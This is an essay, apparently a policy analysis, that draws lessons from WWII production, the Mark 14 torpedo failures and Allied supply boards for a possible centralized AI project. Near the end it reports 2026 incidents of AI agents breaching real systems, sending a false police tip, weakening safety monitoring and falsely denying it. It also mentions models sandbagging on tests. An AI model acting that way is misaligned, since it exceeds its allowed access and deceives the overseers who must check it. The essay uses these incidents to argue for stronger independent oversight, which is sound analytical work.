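Ilzetzki's results are strong evidence that demand made individual plants more productive, but they count only the hours needed to build a standard aircraft. The military flew many aircraft from the factories to modification centers, where workers added the latest design changes and equipment. Between a quarter and a half of all labour on American military aircraft was done at these centers. In one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. If standardizing the factory's product moved work to the modification centers, the factory figures overstate the total labour saved.

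His method also measures how much one production line gained relative to others. If a plant with new orders hired the best welders from a nearby plant, part of its gain was offset by a loss at the other plant.

### Why manufacturing productivity fell

Field reaches a much less favorable conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. He finds that total factor productivity fell by 1.40 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. He calculates it this way:

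Productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × growth in hours worked) − (0.3 × growth in capital)

The weights reflect labour's and capital's shares of income, roughly 70 and 30 percent. By Field's estimate, manufacturing capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, so output had to grow by about 2 percent a year just to keep productivity from falling, before allowing for any extra labour.

By 1944 the government's plants added about 50 percent to the capital that private manufacturers owned. Counting the output of these plants but not their cost would make the war economy look far more efficient than it was.

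In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) prefers to compare 1941 with 1948 because the government controlled so many prices and quantities in between. His wartime estimates are less certain but show an even faster decline, with productivity falling by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. He attributes the decline mostly to the sudden change in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages.

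Some economists, including Robert Gordon, remain unconvinced, partly because it is hard to decide how much a weapon was worth when the government was the only buyer. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was three times as useful, bomber prices didn't effectively rise, but if it was only twice as useful, part of the higher price was inflation and real output was lower. Officials had no good way to tell, so in 1943 the Commerce Department's economists assumed that munitions prices were flat.

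The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, the best-known alternative measure, is no better. By 1944, officials calculated more than half of the index from hours worked, marked up by a guess at how much productivity had risen. Any productivity gain calculated from the index therefore partly reflects that guess.

Evidence from other wars makes Field's result more plausible. American manufacturing workers produced less per hour in 1919 than in 1914. Field also cites research that found lower manufacturing productivity in the first years after the defense buildups for Korea, Vietnam and the Cold War of the 1980s.

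### How plants could improve while the economy got worse

Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Ilzetzki compares each production line with its own earlier performance, while Field includes the productivity lost when factories switch products, such as when a car factory converts to making tanks.

| Period | Product | Hours of work per $100 of output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Cars | 10 |
| First year | Tanks | 20 |
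| Second year | Tanks | 16 |
| Third year | Tanks | 13 |

Output per hour rises by 54 percent between the first and third years of making tanks, but it is still 23 percent lower than when the factory made cars. Ilzetzki's method would measure the improvement in making tanks, while Field's would also include the initial loss.

The factory then goes back to making cars, and much of what its workers learned about tanks becomes useless. Field thinks this matters more than whether productivity fell during the war. He argues that even if productivity had risen, most of the gains would have disappeared when factories stopped making the wartime products.

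A slow, expensive switch can still be worth making, as it was for the Allies, who needed tanks in 1943 more than cheap cars. But the delay and expense are a good reason to switch before an emergency, as the British and French did when they invested in American aircraft factories.

A central AI project would keep making the labs' basic product, so it should lose less from the switch than a car company that started making bombers. But the labs use different software and sometimes different chips. Google trains its models largely on chips of its own design, while other labs rely heavily on Nvidia's. Researchers who had to move to a common system could no longer use some of their experience with the old one, and the project would need time to make up for that.

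### The revision of Speer's armaments miracle

People have often cited Germany's apparent success under Speer as evidence for central direction. An official index of German weapons output more than tripled between early 1942, when he took office, and July 1944.

Budraß and colleagues list several problems with that index. Speer's officials used January and February 1942, when production was unusually low, as the starting point. If output falls from 100 to 80 and then rises to 240, an index that starts at the low point shows it tripling, although it is only 2.4 times the earlier level. The index also left out the large increase between 1938 and 1940, and it counted weapons from occupied countries and older aircraft that workers had merely repaired.

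The same index made German workers look more productive than they were. Output tripled while the armaments workforce grew by about 30 percent, so output per worker seemed to have more than doubled. But the output included weapons made outside Germany, and the workforce figure excluded the people who made them.

Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, recalculated output and labour productivity for the German armaments industry. They found no sudden change in 1942. Production grew throughout the war except in 1941, when both output and productivity fell. They attribute that slump to companies moving work to suppliers and installing new equipment, which disrupted production at first. Some of the growth that Speer claimed credit for was therefore probably a delayed result of those earlier changes.

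Tooze gives Speer a little more credit in an interview with Laurence Rees. He says Speer moved resources ruthlessly from one priority program to another, and that tanks had first priority between the summer of 1942 and the spring of 1943. Any modern industry will make more of one product if it gets enough extra workers and metal. Speer used slide shows, newsreels and a staff of publicity experts to present each of these local gains as proof of a general triumph. Until 1944 the weapons he announced did exist, but that autumn his ministry began adding weeks to the end of the month so that output would still appear to rise.

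The director of a central AI project could also exaggerate its progress, by starting the measurement just after a disappointing model or by moving chips to whichever test the president cared about. Competing labs exaggerate too, but customers can compare their models. A single secret project would have no domestic rival, so outside evaluators would need to see records of its chip use and failed training runs as well as its best results.

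### What to compare a central project with

Measuring how much speed central control added requires estimating what would have happened without it. Field compares the actual American economy with one in which there was no war and manufacturing kept improving as it had in the 1930s. On that assumption, productivity in 1948 was about 27 percent lower than it would have been without the war. This may overstate the loss somewhat, because the fast growth of the 1930s might have slowed anyway. The comparison also measures the effect of the whole war, of which central control was only one part.

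Ilzetzki compares plants that received more orders with plants that received fewer. All of them worked under the same government agencies, so his results are evidence about the effect of demand. Private customers with enough money might have had a similar effect on an aircraft plant. Neither economist shows how quickly the United States would have armed if it had spent the same money with weaker controls.

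For AI, the natural comparison is with what would happen if the labs kept competing. They already face enormous demand and a shortage of chips, and have many billions of dollars of investment. Ilzetzki's findings suggest that such pressure may push them to use chips more efficiently. Pooling their chips would relieve some of that pressure, but the benefit of the extra computing power could easily outweigh any loss of efficiency.

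### How much time pooling could save

Suppose three equally large labs combine their chips. The merged project has three times as much compute as any of them had alone. But each lab's compute was growing anyway, so each would eventually have reached the same level. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time saved is:

T = ln 3 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The total supply of AI chips has probably grown more slowly, perhaps about threefold a year. The last column assumes that the merger stops progress for six months while the labs combine their staff, software and security systems.

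| Yearly growth in compute (g) | Time saved by tripling compute | Net gain after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 8.2 months | 2.2 months |

Six months is a guess. Research would probably slow down rather than stop, but a year at half speed would lose the same amount of time. The Controlled Materials Plan was fully in force only after eight months, and a delay of that length would leave a gain of only six weeks if g is 4. A delay of 29 months, the time between Roosevelt's first mobilization board and the WPB, would turn the gain into a large loss.

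The table also overstates the gain because it leaves out better research methods. Over nine months of normal progress, labs would get more chips and also learn to use them better, but merging brings forward only the chips. Suppose compute grows fourfold each year and better methods also make each chip three times as effective. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so tripling the number of chips saves ln 3 / ln 12 of a year, or about 5.3 months. A merger that took six months would leave the project slightly behind.

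But the labs could also share their secrets. If their combined methods made each chip 1.5 times as effective, the total improvement would be 4.5-fold. That would save ln 4.5 / ln 12 of a year, or about 7.3 months, which would put the project slightly ahead.

The labs are also unlikely to have equal compute. If the largest already had half of the combined total, merging would only double its compute. With g at 4, that would save six months, and the merger delay would use up all of it.

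Pooling compute gives a one-time gain, because the government can merge the same labs only once. After that, progress depends on how quickly the project gets new chips and ideas. Suppose competition would have kept each lab's compute growing fourfold a year, but the central project's compute grows only threefold because investors leave or officials approve purchases too slowly. Even with no merger delay, the project's initial threefold compute advantage over a single independent lab would disappear in ln 3 / ln(4/3) years, or about 3.8 years.

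A government could speed up research more by moving chips from other uses. Labs need many of their chips to run models for paying customers. A project that cut back this service to do more research would lose revenue and have to explain to hospitals and businesses why the tools they relied on had become slower or unavailable.

### How fast the competing labs are moving

The value of any head start also depends on how fast AI research is progressing. In 2026, Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative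 because it thought publication could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning.

If progress doubles in speed, a fixed improvement saves half as much time, so an advantage of 5.3 months shrinks to less than three. A six-month interruption then prevents as much progress as labs used to make in a year. Faster research therefore strengthens the case against a merger that would halt it, even briefly.

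OpenAI's own figures also point to rapid change, at least for short tasks. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own, completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates may not apply to research as a whole. The rates also don't show how much sooner OpenAI finished its next model.

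In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment, which slightly favors pooling resources. But The News International reported that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

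These reports conflict less than they seem to. As with the aircraft plants, a lab can become much faster at one kind of work while the whole process speeds up much less. If AI writes code in minutes but researchers still wait weeks for a training run, the next model won't arrive much sooner. The companies also measured different things, and each had commercial reasons to describe its progress in a particular way.

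If one lab has learned to automate research much better than the others, a central project could give that lab's tools to everyone and run them on all the available chips. That could produce a much larger gain than we would expect from the pooling calculation. But the government might get much of this benefit by paying the leading lab to license its tools, without stopping anyone's work for a merger.

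Before deciding, officials could use the Defense Production Act to ask every large lab for the kind of internal records that METR saw at Anthropic. They would need to know how much compute each lab used for research, how long its experiments waited for chips, and how much its own AI tools had shortened the time between models. Pooling chips would be worth considering if most experiments were waiting for them, but if they were waiting for people to check results, more chips would add to the backlog of unchecked results.

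## Catching and correcting mistakes

Leaving results unchecked can do serious harm. American submarines went to war in December 1941 with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep, often exploded too early and sometimes did not explode at all. The Navy took 21 months to fix these faults.

### How the Mark 14 passed its tests

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed, tested and bought American torpedoes, and did most of this work at one station in Newport, Rhode Island. After the First World War, New England's members of Congress helped get the Navy's other torpedo factory closed, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011). New England politicians and labour leaders later opposed reopening it, according to *U.S. Navy Torpedoes* (Milford, 1996). Newport therefore had no American rival whose test results could have cast doubt on its own.

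The Bureau wanted the Mark 14 to explode underneath a ship, because battleships had outer compartments that absorbed explosions against the side. It secretly developed an exploder that responded to the magnetic field of a steel hull, and approved it after two live shots, one of which failed. By the 1930s, the submarines' main job was changing from attacking battleships to sinking merchant ships, which had no such protection. Matthews points out that the Navy kept the complicated exploder anyway.

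Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, so the Navy was reluctant to destroy them in tests. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) explains that practice torpedoes carried an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. If the torpedo passed under the target ship, officials counted the test as a success. Before the war the Navy never tested a production torpedo against a real target.

The depth fault was harder to detect. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, explains that the Mark 14 controlled its depth by sensing water pressure. Designers had moved the sensor toward the tail, where it did not respond properly. Newport's depth recorder also measured pressure, and it was placed where the pressure did not match the torpedo's true depth. Both instruments erred in the same way, so a torpedo set for 10 feet could run at 20 while the recorder still showed 10. Newport occasionally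 fired torpedoes through nets as a check, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, officials believed the recorder because nets drifted and sagged.

In 1938 a group of destroyers fired torpedoes in a practice off California, and half of them did not work properly. Many came up with mud on their noses from hitting the bottom, 90 feet down. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

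### Twenty-one months of complaints

In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippines made 45 attacks with at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships. Captains complained, and in January 1942 the Bureau of Ordnance sent experts to Pearl Harbor. A staff officer who watched them recalled that the team's leader found nothing wrong with the crews' procedures and set a gyroscope backward himself. The team's report still blamed the crews. The Navy removed a number of captains for incompetence or timidity, some of them unfairly.

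The Bureau had some reason to doubt that its torpedoes were at fault, since a captain who misjudges a ship's speed will miss even with a perfect torpedo, and reports from different commands contradicted each other. The official history attributes the Bureau's resistance to misplaced confidence rather than a cover-up, though this is the Bureau's own account. Milford thinks the scandal was the Bureau's refusal to check the faults quickly, not their presence in a fairly new weapon.

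The depth was easy to check. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau replied that his crews had not balanced the torpedoes correctly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. By then submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. After Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, got angry at the Bureau, it ran its own tests and admitted the fault on August 1.

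Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, the magnetic exploder's problems became obvious. The earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and the Bureau had not allowed for this properly. On April 9, 1943, the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded early and caused only light damage to one ship.

Most captains wanted to switch the magnetic exploder off. Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led its development and now commanded submarines in Australia, refused to allow it. Some captains switched it off anyway once out of sight of land, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Cox adds that they then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using extra torpedoes. Switching it off in secret probably sank more ships, but it also gave headquarters a false record of how the exploder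 was performing. Admiral Chester Nimitz finally ordered the Pacific Fleet to deactivate it on June 24, 1943.

That left the contact exploder, which was supposed to go off when the torpedo struck a hull. In July the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large tanker and then fired a dozen more torpedoes at it, one at a time, without an explosion. Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, ordered tests in which torpedoes were fired at an underwater cliff and dummy warheads were dropped from a crane. The tests showed that a direct hit at high speed crushed part of the firing mechanism, so the best shots were the most likely to fail. The Bureau responded promptly this time, but workshops at Pearl Harbor had already designed a repair. The Navy corrected the fault in September 1943.

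A few months later the Bureau's chief, Admiral Blandy, wrote that the work should have been done years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. He ordered the Bureau to test every torpedo device in conditions as close as possible to battle before adopting it.

Newport's monopoly was only partly to blame for this. It let the Bureau ignore bad news. In 1940 the Bureau dismissed an accurate intelligence report on Japan's best torpedo because it did not believe Japan could build a better one than its own. But Japan's navy made reliable torpedoes without an American-style system of competing factories, by firing them at real ships before the war. A second American factory would have helped only if it had measured depth in a different way. Secrecy does not fully explain the delay either, since Los Alamos was at least as secret and abandoned its plutonium gun soon after measurements showed that it would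 fail.

### Cracked ships

Shipbuilders found their most serious mistake more quickly because it was hard to overlook. In January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* broke nearly in two while tied up in calm water at Portland, Oregon. Liberty ships were cracking too. The shipyards had saved time by welding hulls instead of riveting them. A riveted seam often stopped a crack, but in a welded hull the crack could run from one steel plate into the next. Cracks typically began at sharp corners, such as those of cargo hatches, and spread most easily in cold weather.

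A Navy-led board began investigating cracks in merchant ships in the spring of 1943. Builders rounded the hatch corners and added riveted strips to stop cracks. These changes reduced the danger before metallurgists fully understood why the steel became brittle. By the end of the investigation, about a fifth of some 4,700 welded merchant ships had cracked, though most of the cracks were minor.

Some people initially blamed fraud. *U.S. Steel Tests*, a newspaper report from March 1943, describes evidence from Carnegie-Illinois employees that the steel company had faked strength and chemistry tests on plates for the Navy and the Maritime Commission. But honest testing would have passed much of the same metal because the standard procedure, like the one at Newport, could miss the fault even when inspectors followed it. The tests did not measure how easily a crack would spread through cold steel.

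### The Truman Committee and the Lockland engines

The Carnegie-Illinois employees testified before a Senate committee, which Harry Truman had proposed in February 1941 to investigate defense contracts. The committee started with seven members and $15,000. Truman asked radio listeners to report wrongdoing, and thousands wrote in, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*.

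In January 1943, Army inspectors told the Truman Committee that the Wright Aeronautical factory in Lockland, Ohio, was delivering faulty aircraft engines. According to TIME's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943), the committee passed this on to Wright and the Army, who found little wrong. The committee then took 1,300 pages of testimony itself and concluded that Wright had falsified tests and forged inspection reports. The Army had transferred inspectors who refused to accept bad material. Some Army officials called it "insubordination" to write to members of Congress about such problems.

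The Army had given Wright's factory its top inspection rating, which left most of the checking to the company. Wright earned the rating under an excellent chief inspector, who left soon afterward. In April 1943 the Army lowered the rating and doubled the time each engine had to run before delivery. Further checks found that about 30 percent of spare parts did not match the blueprints.

Output then collapsed. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) lists 1,481 engines in April against a target of 1,800, and 829 in May against a target of 1,700. The shortfall in those two months would have equipped nearly 600 twin-engine B-25 bombers. TIME later reported that production had fallen 85 percent from its March peak, amid rumors that the committee had terrified inspectors.

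The Army reviewed engines from the three months before the crackdown and found that they had flown for an average of 669 hours and performed satisfactorily. The Navy's aviation chief also thought the loss of output was out of proportion to the faults. This suggests that the crackdown went too far, but the Army was judging its own supervision, and the average could be good even if a few engines had failed fatally. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* blames defective engines from Curtiss-Wright, the parent company, for the deaths of student pilots. The committee was probably right about the inspections and less reliable about how dangerous the engines were.

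| Mistake | Early warning | What established it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo depth | Muddy torpedoes in 1938 | Lockwood's net tests, June 1942 | August 1942, four years after the warning |
| Magnetic exploder | Captains' reports from early in the war | More patrol reports and intercepted Japanese messages | June 1943, after 18 months of war |
| Contact exploder | Complaints of duds, which the other faults obscured | *Tinosa*'s attack and the cliff tests, mid-1943 | September 1943, after 21 months of war |
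| Ship fractures | Cracks in early welded ships | Visible failures and a technical board | Design changes within months, though cracks continued |
| Engine inspection | Inspectors' letters, January 1943 | Senate hearings and an Army inquiry | April 1943, after three months |

People outside the organization responsible for the product found or forced most of these corrections. Their success depended on evidence that the organization did not control, such as a net or a broken ship. Secrecy limited what the committee could investigate, however. When Truman's staff asked about the vast construction site at Hanford in 1943, Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry.

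### Aircraft programs that planners did not believe

Officials sometimes keep using a figure after they know it is wrong. The economist Ely Devons worked in the planning division of Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production, which directed more than 1.8 million workers at its peak, and he studied its planning in *Planning in Practice* (1950). For the first years of the war, the ministry's programs called for more aircraft than its own planners expected factories to build, partly because ministers thought a high target would increase effort in the factories.

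Other officials had to order engines, propellers and instruments to match the program. If they each corrected its figures separately, their orders might not match, even if each correction was sensible. Suppose the program promised 100 bombers a month and everyone privately expected 80. If the engine planners ordered for 80 and the propeller planners for 100, the ministry would have 20 unused sets of propellers every month. One official could not just put the true figure in the program, because contracts and other departments' plans depended on the published one. Early in 1943 the ministry adopted what it called a realistic program, at about the time the American Joint Chiefs were cutting theirs.

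Newport's officials trusted a bad number, so better measurement would have helped them. It would not have helped the British planners, who distrusted their number but used it anyway. Their ministry needed someone with the authority to publish disappointing figures and make everyone use them.

### One approval or two

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, ask how an organization's structure affects the mistakes it makes. They assume that everyone who judges a project sometimes rejects a good one or accepts a bad one. In what they call a polyarchy, such as a market, two units judge projects independently and either can go ahead. In a hierarchy, both have to approve. If each unit approves a particular project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is:

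- Either can approve: 1 − (1 − p)²
- Both must approve: p²

Suppose a reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones.

| | Good project goes ahead | Bad project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two can approve | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 1 − 0.7² = 51% |
| Both must approve | 0.8² = 64% | 0.3² = 9% |

Letting either reviewer approve a project loses only 4 percent of the good projects but lets through about half of the bad ones. Requiring both to approve blocks 91 percent of the bad projects but also 36 percent of the good ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the two acceptance rates always differ by 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single reviewer approves the project. The first structure, which they call a polyarchy, therefore accepts more projects of every kind unless reviewers never make mistakes.

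The better structure depends on how many projects are good and how much a bad one costs. Suppose 80 of 100 projects are good, each good project gains $10 million, and each bad one loses $10 million. If either reviewer can approve a project, about 77 good and 10 bad projects go ahead, for a net gain of $666 million. If both must approve, the net gain is $494 million. But if each bad project loses $100 million, letting either reviewer approve produces a net loss of $252 million, while requiring both produces a net gain of $332 million.

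The model assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer relies on the first one's data, a bad project that passes the first review will probably pass the second, and its chance of passing both rises from 9 percent toward 30. Newport's recorder was not an independent check on the torpedo's depth control.

Requiring two approvals can also protect an existing mistake, because the correction needs approval too. The submariners wanted to switch off the magnetic exploder, but the Bureau and then Christie could refuse. The structure that is best at stopping a bad weapon before production may therefore be slow to fix one that has already been approved.

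### Several labs or one project

Competing AI labs resemble a polyarchy with more than two units. If five labs could each build a dangerous model, and each had a 30 percent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. A single project that required two independent approvals would cut that to 9 percent, but would also hold back 36 percent of good models.

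A government could instead leave the labs separate and require its own approval for every release. If it judged each lab's model independently and as accurately as the labs did, the chance of at least one bad release would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38 percent, and a good model would almost certainly reach the public through at least one lab. If the government made the same judgment about all five models, the chance of a bad release would fall to 25 percent, but the chance of a good one would also fall, to 80 percent. The single project is still the safest in this example, provided that its two reviewers are independent.

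Independent testing is harder to arrange inside one project. Customers can compare competing labs' models, but a secret project could have a fault in its test methods, as the Mark 14 torpedo program did, and nobody else in the country would be running different tests that might reveal it.

### How long AI incidents took to surface in 2026

Some faults take months to surface even when several labs are developing frontier AI. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

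In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic found other unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

These delays are much shorter than the Navy's 21 months, but they cover only incidents that companies eventually found and disclosed. Nobody knows how many others there were, or how long they have gone unnoticed.

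Several labs also made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. Three disclosures made it easier to see that the problem was not limited to one company. But the similar mistakes also mean that separate labs are less independent than the simple calculation assumes.

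Unlike a torpedo, AI can also interfere with the instruments meant to check it. According to ABC News, in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. A monitor that an agent can change is of little use for checking that agent. The White House Accord calls for companies to have an outside auditor but has no legal force.

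### Safeguards for a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes several ways for a government project to find its own mistakes. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modeled on CRITIC, a system for sending intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

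Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel of experts outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and they would have a right of appeal. This process is based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. The proposal also calls for stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, because current law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", and the danger from an AI model may be hard to specify in advance.

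Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting one designated official. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, with a board making the final decision. Someone could use this power for sabotage, but the need for senior approval would limit that risk. Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the assembly line.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it authority to block the project's decisions. The technical teams would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that going ahead was safe) before a large training run, after the initial training, before staff used the model internally and before the model gained new permissions. The board would need more than a simple majority to approve. According to the proposal, nobody can yet make a complete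 safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses would probably be necessary.

Two other groups would check the board's information. Internal auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe without having to decide whether to accept it.

| Safeguard | Would it have exposed the torpedo's depth fault? |
|---|---|
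| Regular reports | No. Newport would have reported its faulty recorder's readings |
| Dissent panel | Probably, if the destroyer crews could have used it in 1938 |
| Power to stop work | Unlikely. Newport's staff did not suspect a fault |
| Board approval | Only if the board had insisted on shots at a real target |
| Internal audit | Probably, if the auditors had run their own net tests |
| Separate risk estimates | Not if the team had used Newport's data |

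The dissent panel would be open only to the project's employees and contractors, but the people who knew that the Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep were the crews who used it. An AI project would need to give the same right of complaint to the agencies, companies and outside researchers that used its models.

Internal auditors would need their own computing power and access to the models so they wouldn't have to rely on the technical teams' results. They would also need protection from the project's director. The proposal suggests a special inspector general with legal power to demand records. Someone in Congress would also need access to the findings, or a director could stop an inquiry as easily as Stimson stopped Truman's.

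Independent critics can be wrong, as the fall in engine production at Lockland suggests. A project that stopped for every alarm might make little progress, and its leaders would then be tempted to weaken the alarms. A reasonable compromise is to let junior staff order a short pause but require stronger evidence for a long one, provided that someone can investigate quickly. The investigation may need little equipment, as when Lockwood tested torpedoes by firing a few into a fishing net.

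Blandy's rule about realistic testing is harder to follow with AI. Torpedoes with practice heads behaved differently from those with real warheads because their weights differed, but a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities if it recognizes the test. Auditors could also examine random samples of the model's real work, but they would find some faults only after the model was in use.

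## Pooling the work with allies and rivals

Foreign partners can check a project's work and contribute money, scientists and scarce materials. In return they want some of its secrets and a say in how it uses the results. The United States and Britain negotiated over these terms throughout the war, and settled them much more easily for metals and food than for the atomic bomb.

### From the Tizard Mission to Lend-Lease

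In September 1940 the British scientist Sir Henry Tizard led a mission to Washington to share his country's military research. The mission brought the cavity magnetron for radar and news of British work on atomic bombs. Britain had more inventions than its factories could produce, and hoped American industry would help produce them. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, had privately advised British officers on how to present the offer.

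Supplies soon became a bigger problem than ideas. Britain paid cash for American weapons until it was nearly out of dollars. In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president supply allies without immediate payment. By the end of the war the program had provided about $50 billion in aid, most of it to the British Empire and about a fifth to the Soviet Union.

Even so, Britain made most of its own weapons. Hall and Wrigley (1956) calculate in *Studies of Overseas Supply*, a British official history, that British factories made 69.5 percent of the munitions available to the British Commonwealth during the war. Lend-Lease supplied 17.3 percent, cash purchases from the United States 3.7 percent, Canada 7.9 percent and the rest of the Commonwealth 1.6 percent. Britain also sent aid the other way, at a cost of nearly 9 percent of its war spending, while Lend-Lease to the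 Commonwealth took about 11 percent of American war spending.

Britain and the United States never divided the work according to what each could make most efficiently. Britain kept making some of nearly everything and asked the Americans to fill the gaps. It did not stop making tanks to free the workers for something else, for example, because in 1940 it could neither pay for enough American tanks nor be sure of getting them. Giving up tank production would also have meant losing British designs.

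### What the Combined Boards could decide

After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt and Churchill set up five Combined Boards to coordinate supplies. Most had one British and one American member.

| Board | Task | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions Assignments (January 1942) | Divide finished weapons | The British and American military chiefs settled disagreements |
| Raw Materials (January 1942) | Divide metals, rubber and other materials | National departments carried out its decisions |
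| Shipping Adjustment (January 1942) | Coordinate merchant ships | Each country kept control of its own ships |
| Production and Resources (June 1942) | Combine the two production programs | It had no authority over the armed services |
| Food (June 1942) | Plan food supplies | It could only make recommendations |

In *Memoranda on Combined Production and Resources Board and Combined Food Board*, Roosevelt (1942) told Donald Nelson to merge British and American production into "a single integrated program". Nelson couldn't do it because the armed services would not cooperate. The production board did some useful work on escort ships, but it shifted its focus mainly to goods such as textiles, coal, tires and trucks.

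The raw materials board was more effective, and made 457 numbered decisions. Its charter required every part of both governments to carry them out. That requirement had force in London because the Prime Minister and War Cabinet backed the board, but in Washington the board could not overrule the Lend-Lease office, which answered to Congress.

The boards had no money of their own and could not buy materials or sign contracts. They got results mostly by settling each recommendation with the departments before issuing it. The production board first failed to reach agreement in early 1944, in a dispute over cotton textiles, and the British Minister of Production had to intervene. The two governments usually sent special negotiators to handle the largest questions instead of using the boards.

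Some American officials wanted to give the production board authority over the other boards, but their drafts were never adopted. Hall and Wrigley think more powerful boards would have provoked too much jealousy to survive. Their account relies mainly on British records and on praise from the boards' own members, so it may be too favorable. But the boards lasted until the end of the war, and the food board continued into 1946 because food was still short, according to the State Department's *Work of the Combined Food Board, the Combined Raw Materials Board*.

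The Allies dealt with the Soviet Union differently, promising it fixed supplies in written protocols. These supplies came ahead of other claims on the common pool. Britain sometimes wished for similar guarantees, but Hall and Wrigley think it did better without them, because the Americans gave more than they could have promised in advance.

### Atomic cooperation from 1940 to the Quebec Agreement

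Britain was ahead in atomic research at first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons most physicists had assumed. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

That October, Roosevelt proposed working together. Brown argues in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead and did not see how expensive the work would become. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had also warned him that whoever owned a uranium separation plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world.

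Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, told Churchill that its early research was "a dwindling asset". James Conant reached a similar conclusion that December. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a letter in which Conant argued that the only good reason to share a military secret with an ally was to help win the current war. Because Britain was not making bomb material, he saw little reason to tell the British how to make it.

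Conant expected some retaliation. Canada might stop supplying heavy water, which some reactors need, and the Americans might have trouble getting enough uranium, but he thought the United States could manage. He and Bush also suspected that Britain wanted the information for its postwar industry. Roosevelt agreed to restrict what the British received, Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. In a telegram from early 1943, later published by the State Department, Churchill complained that the Americans still wanted British results while refusing to provide their own.

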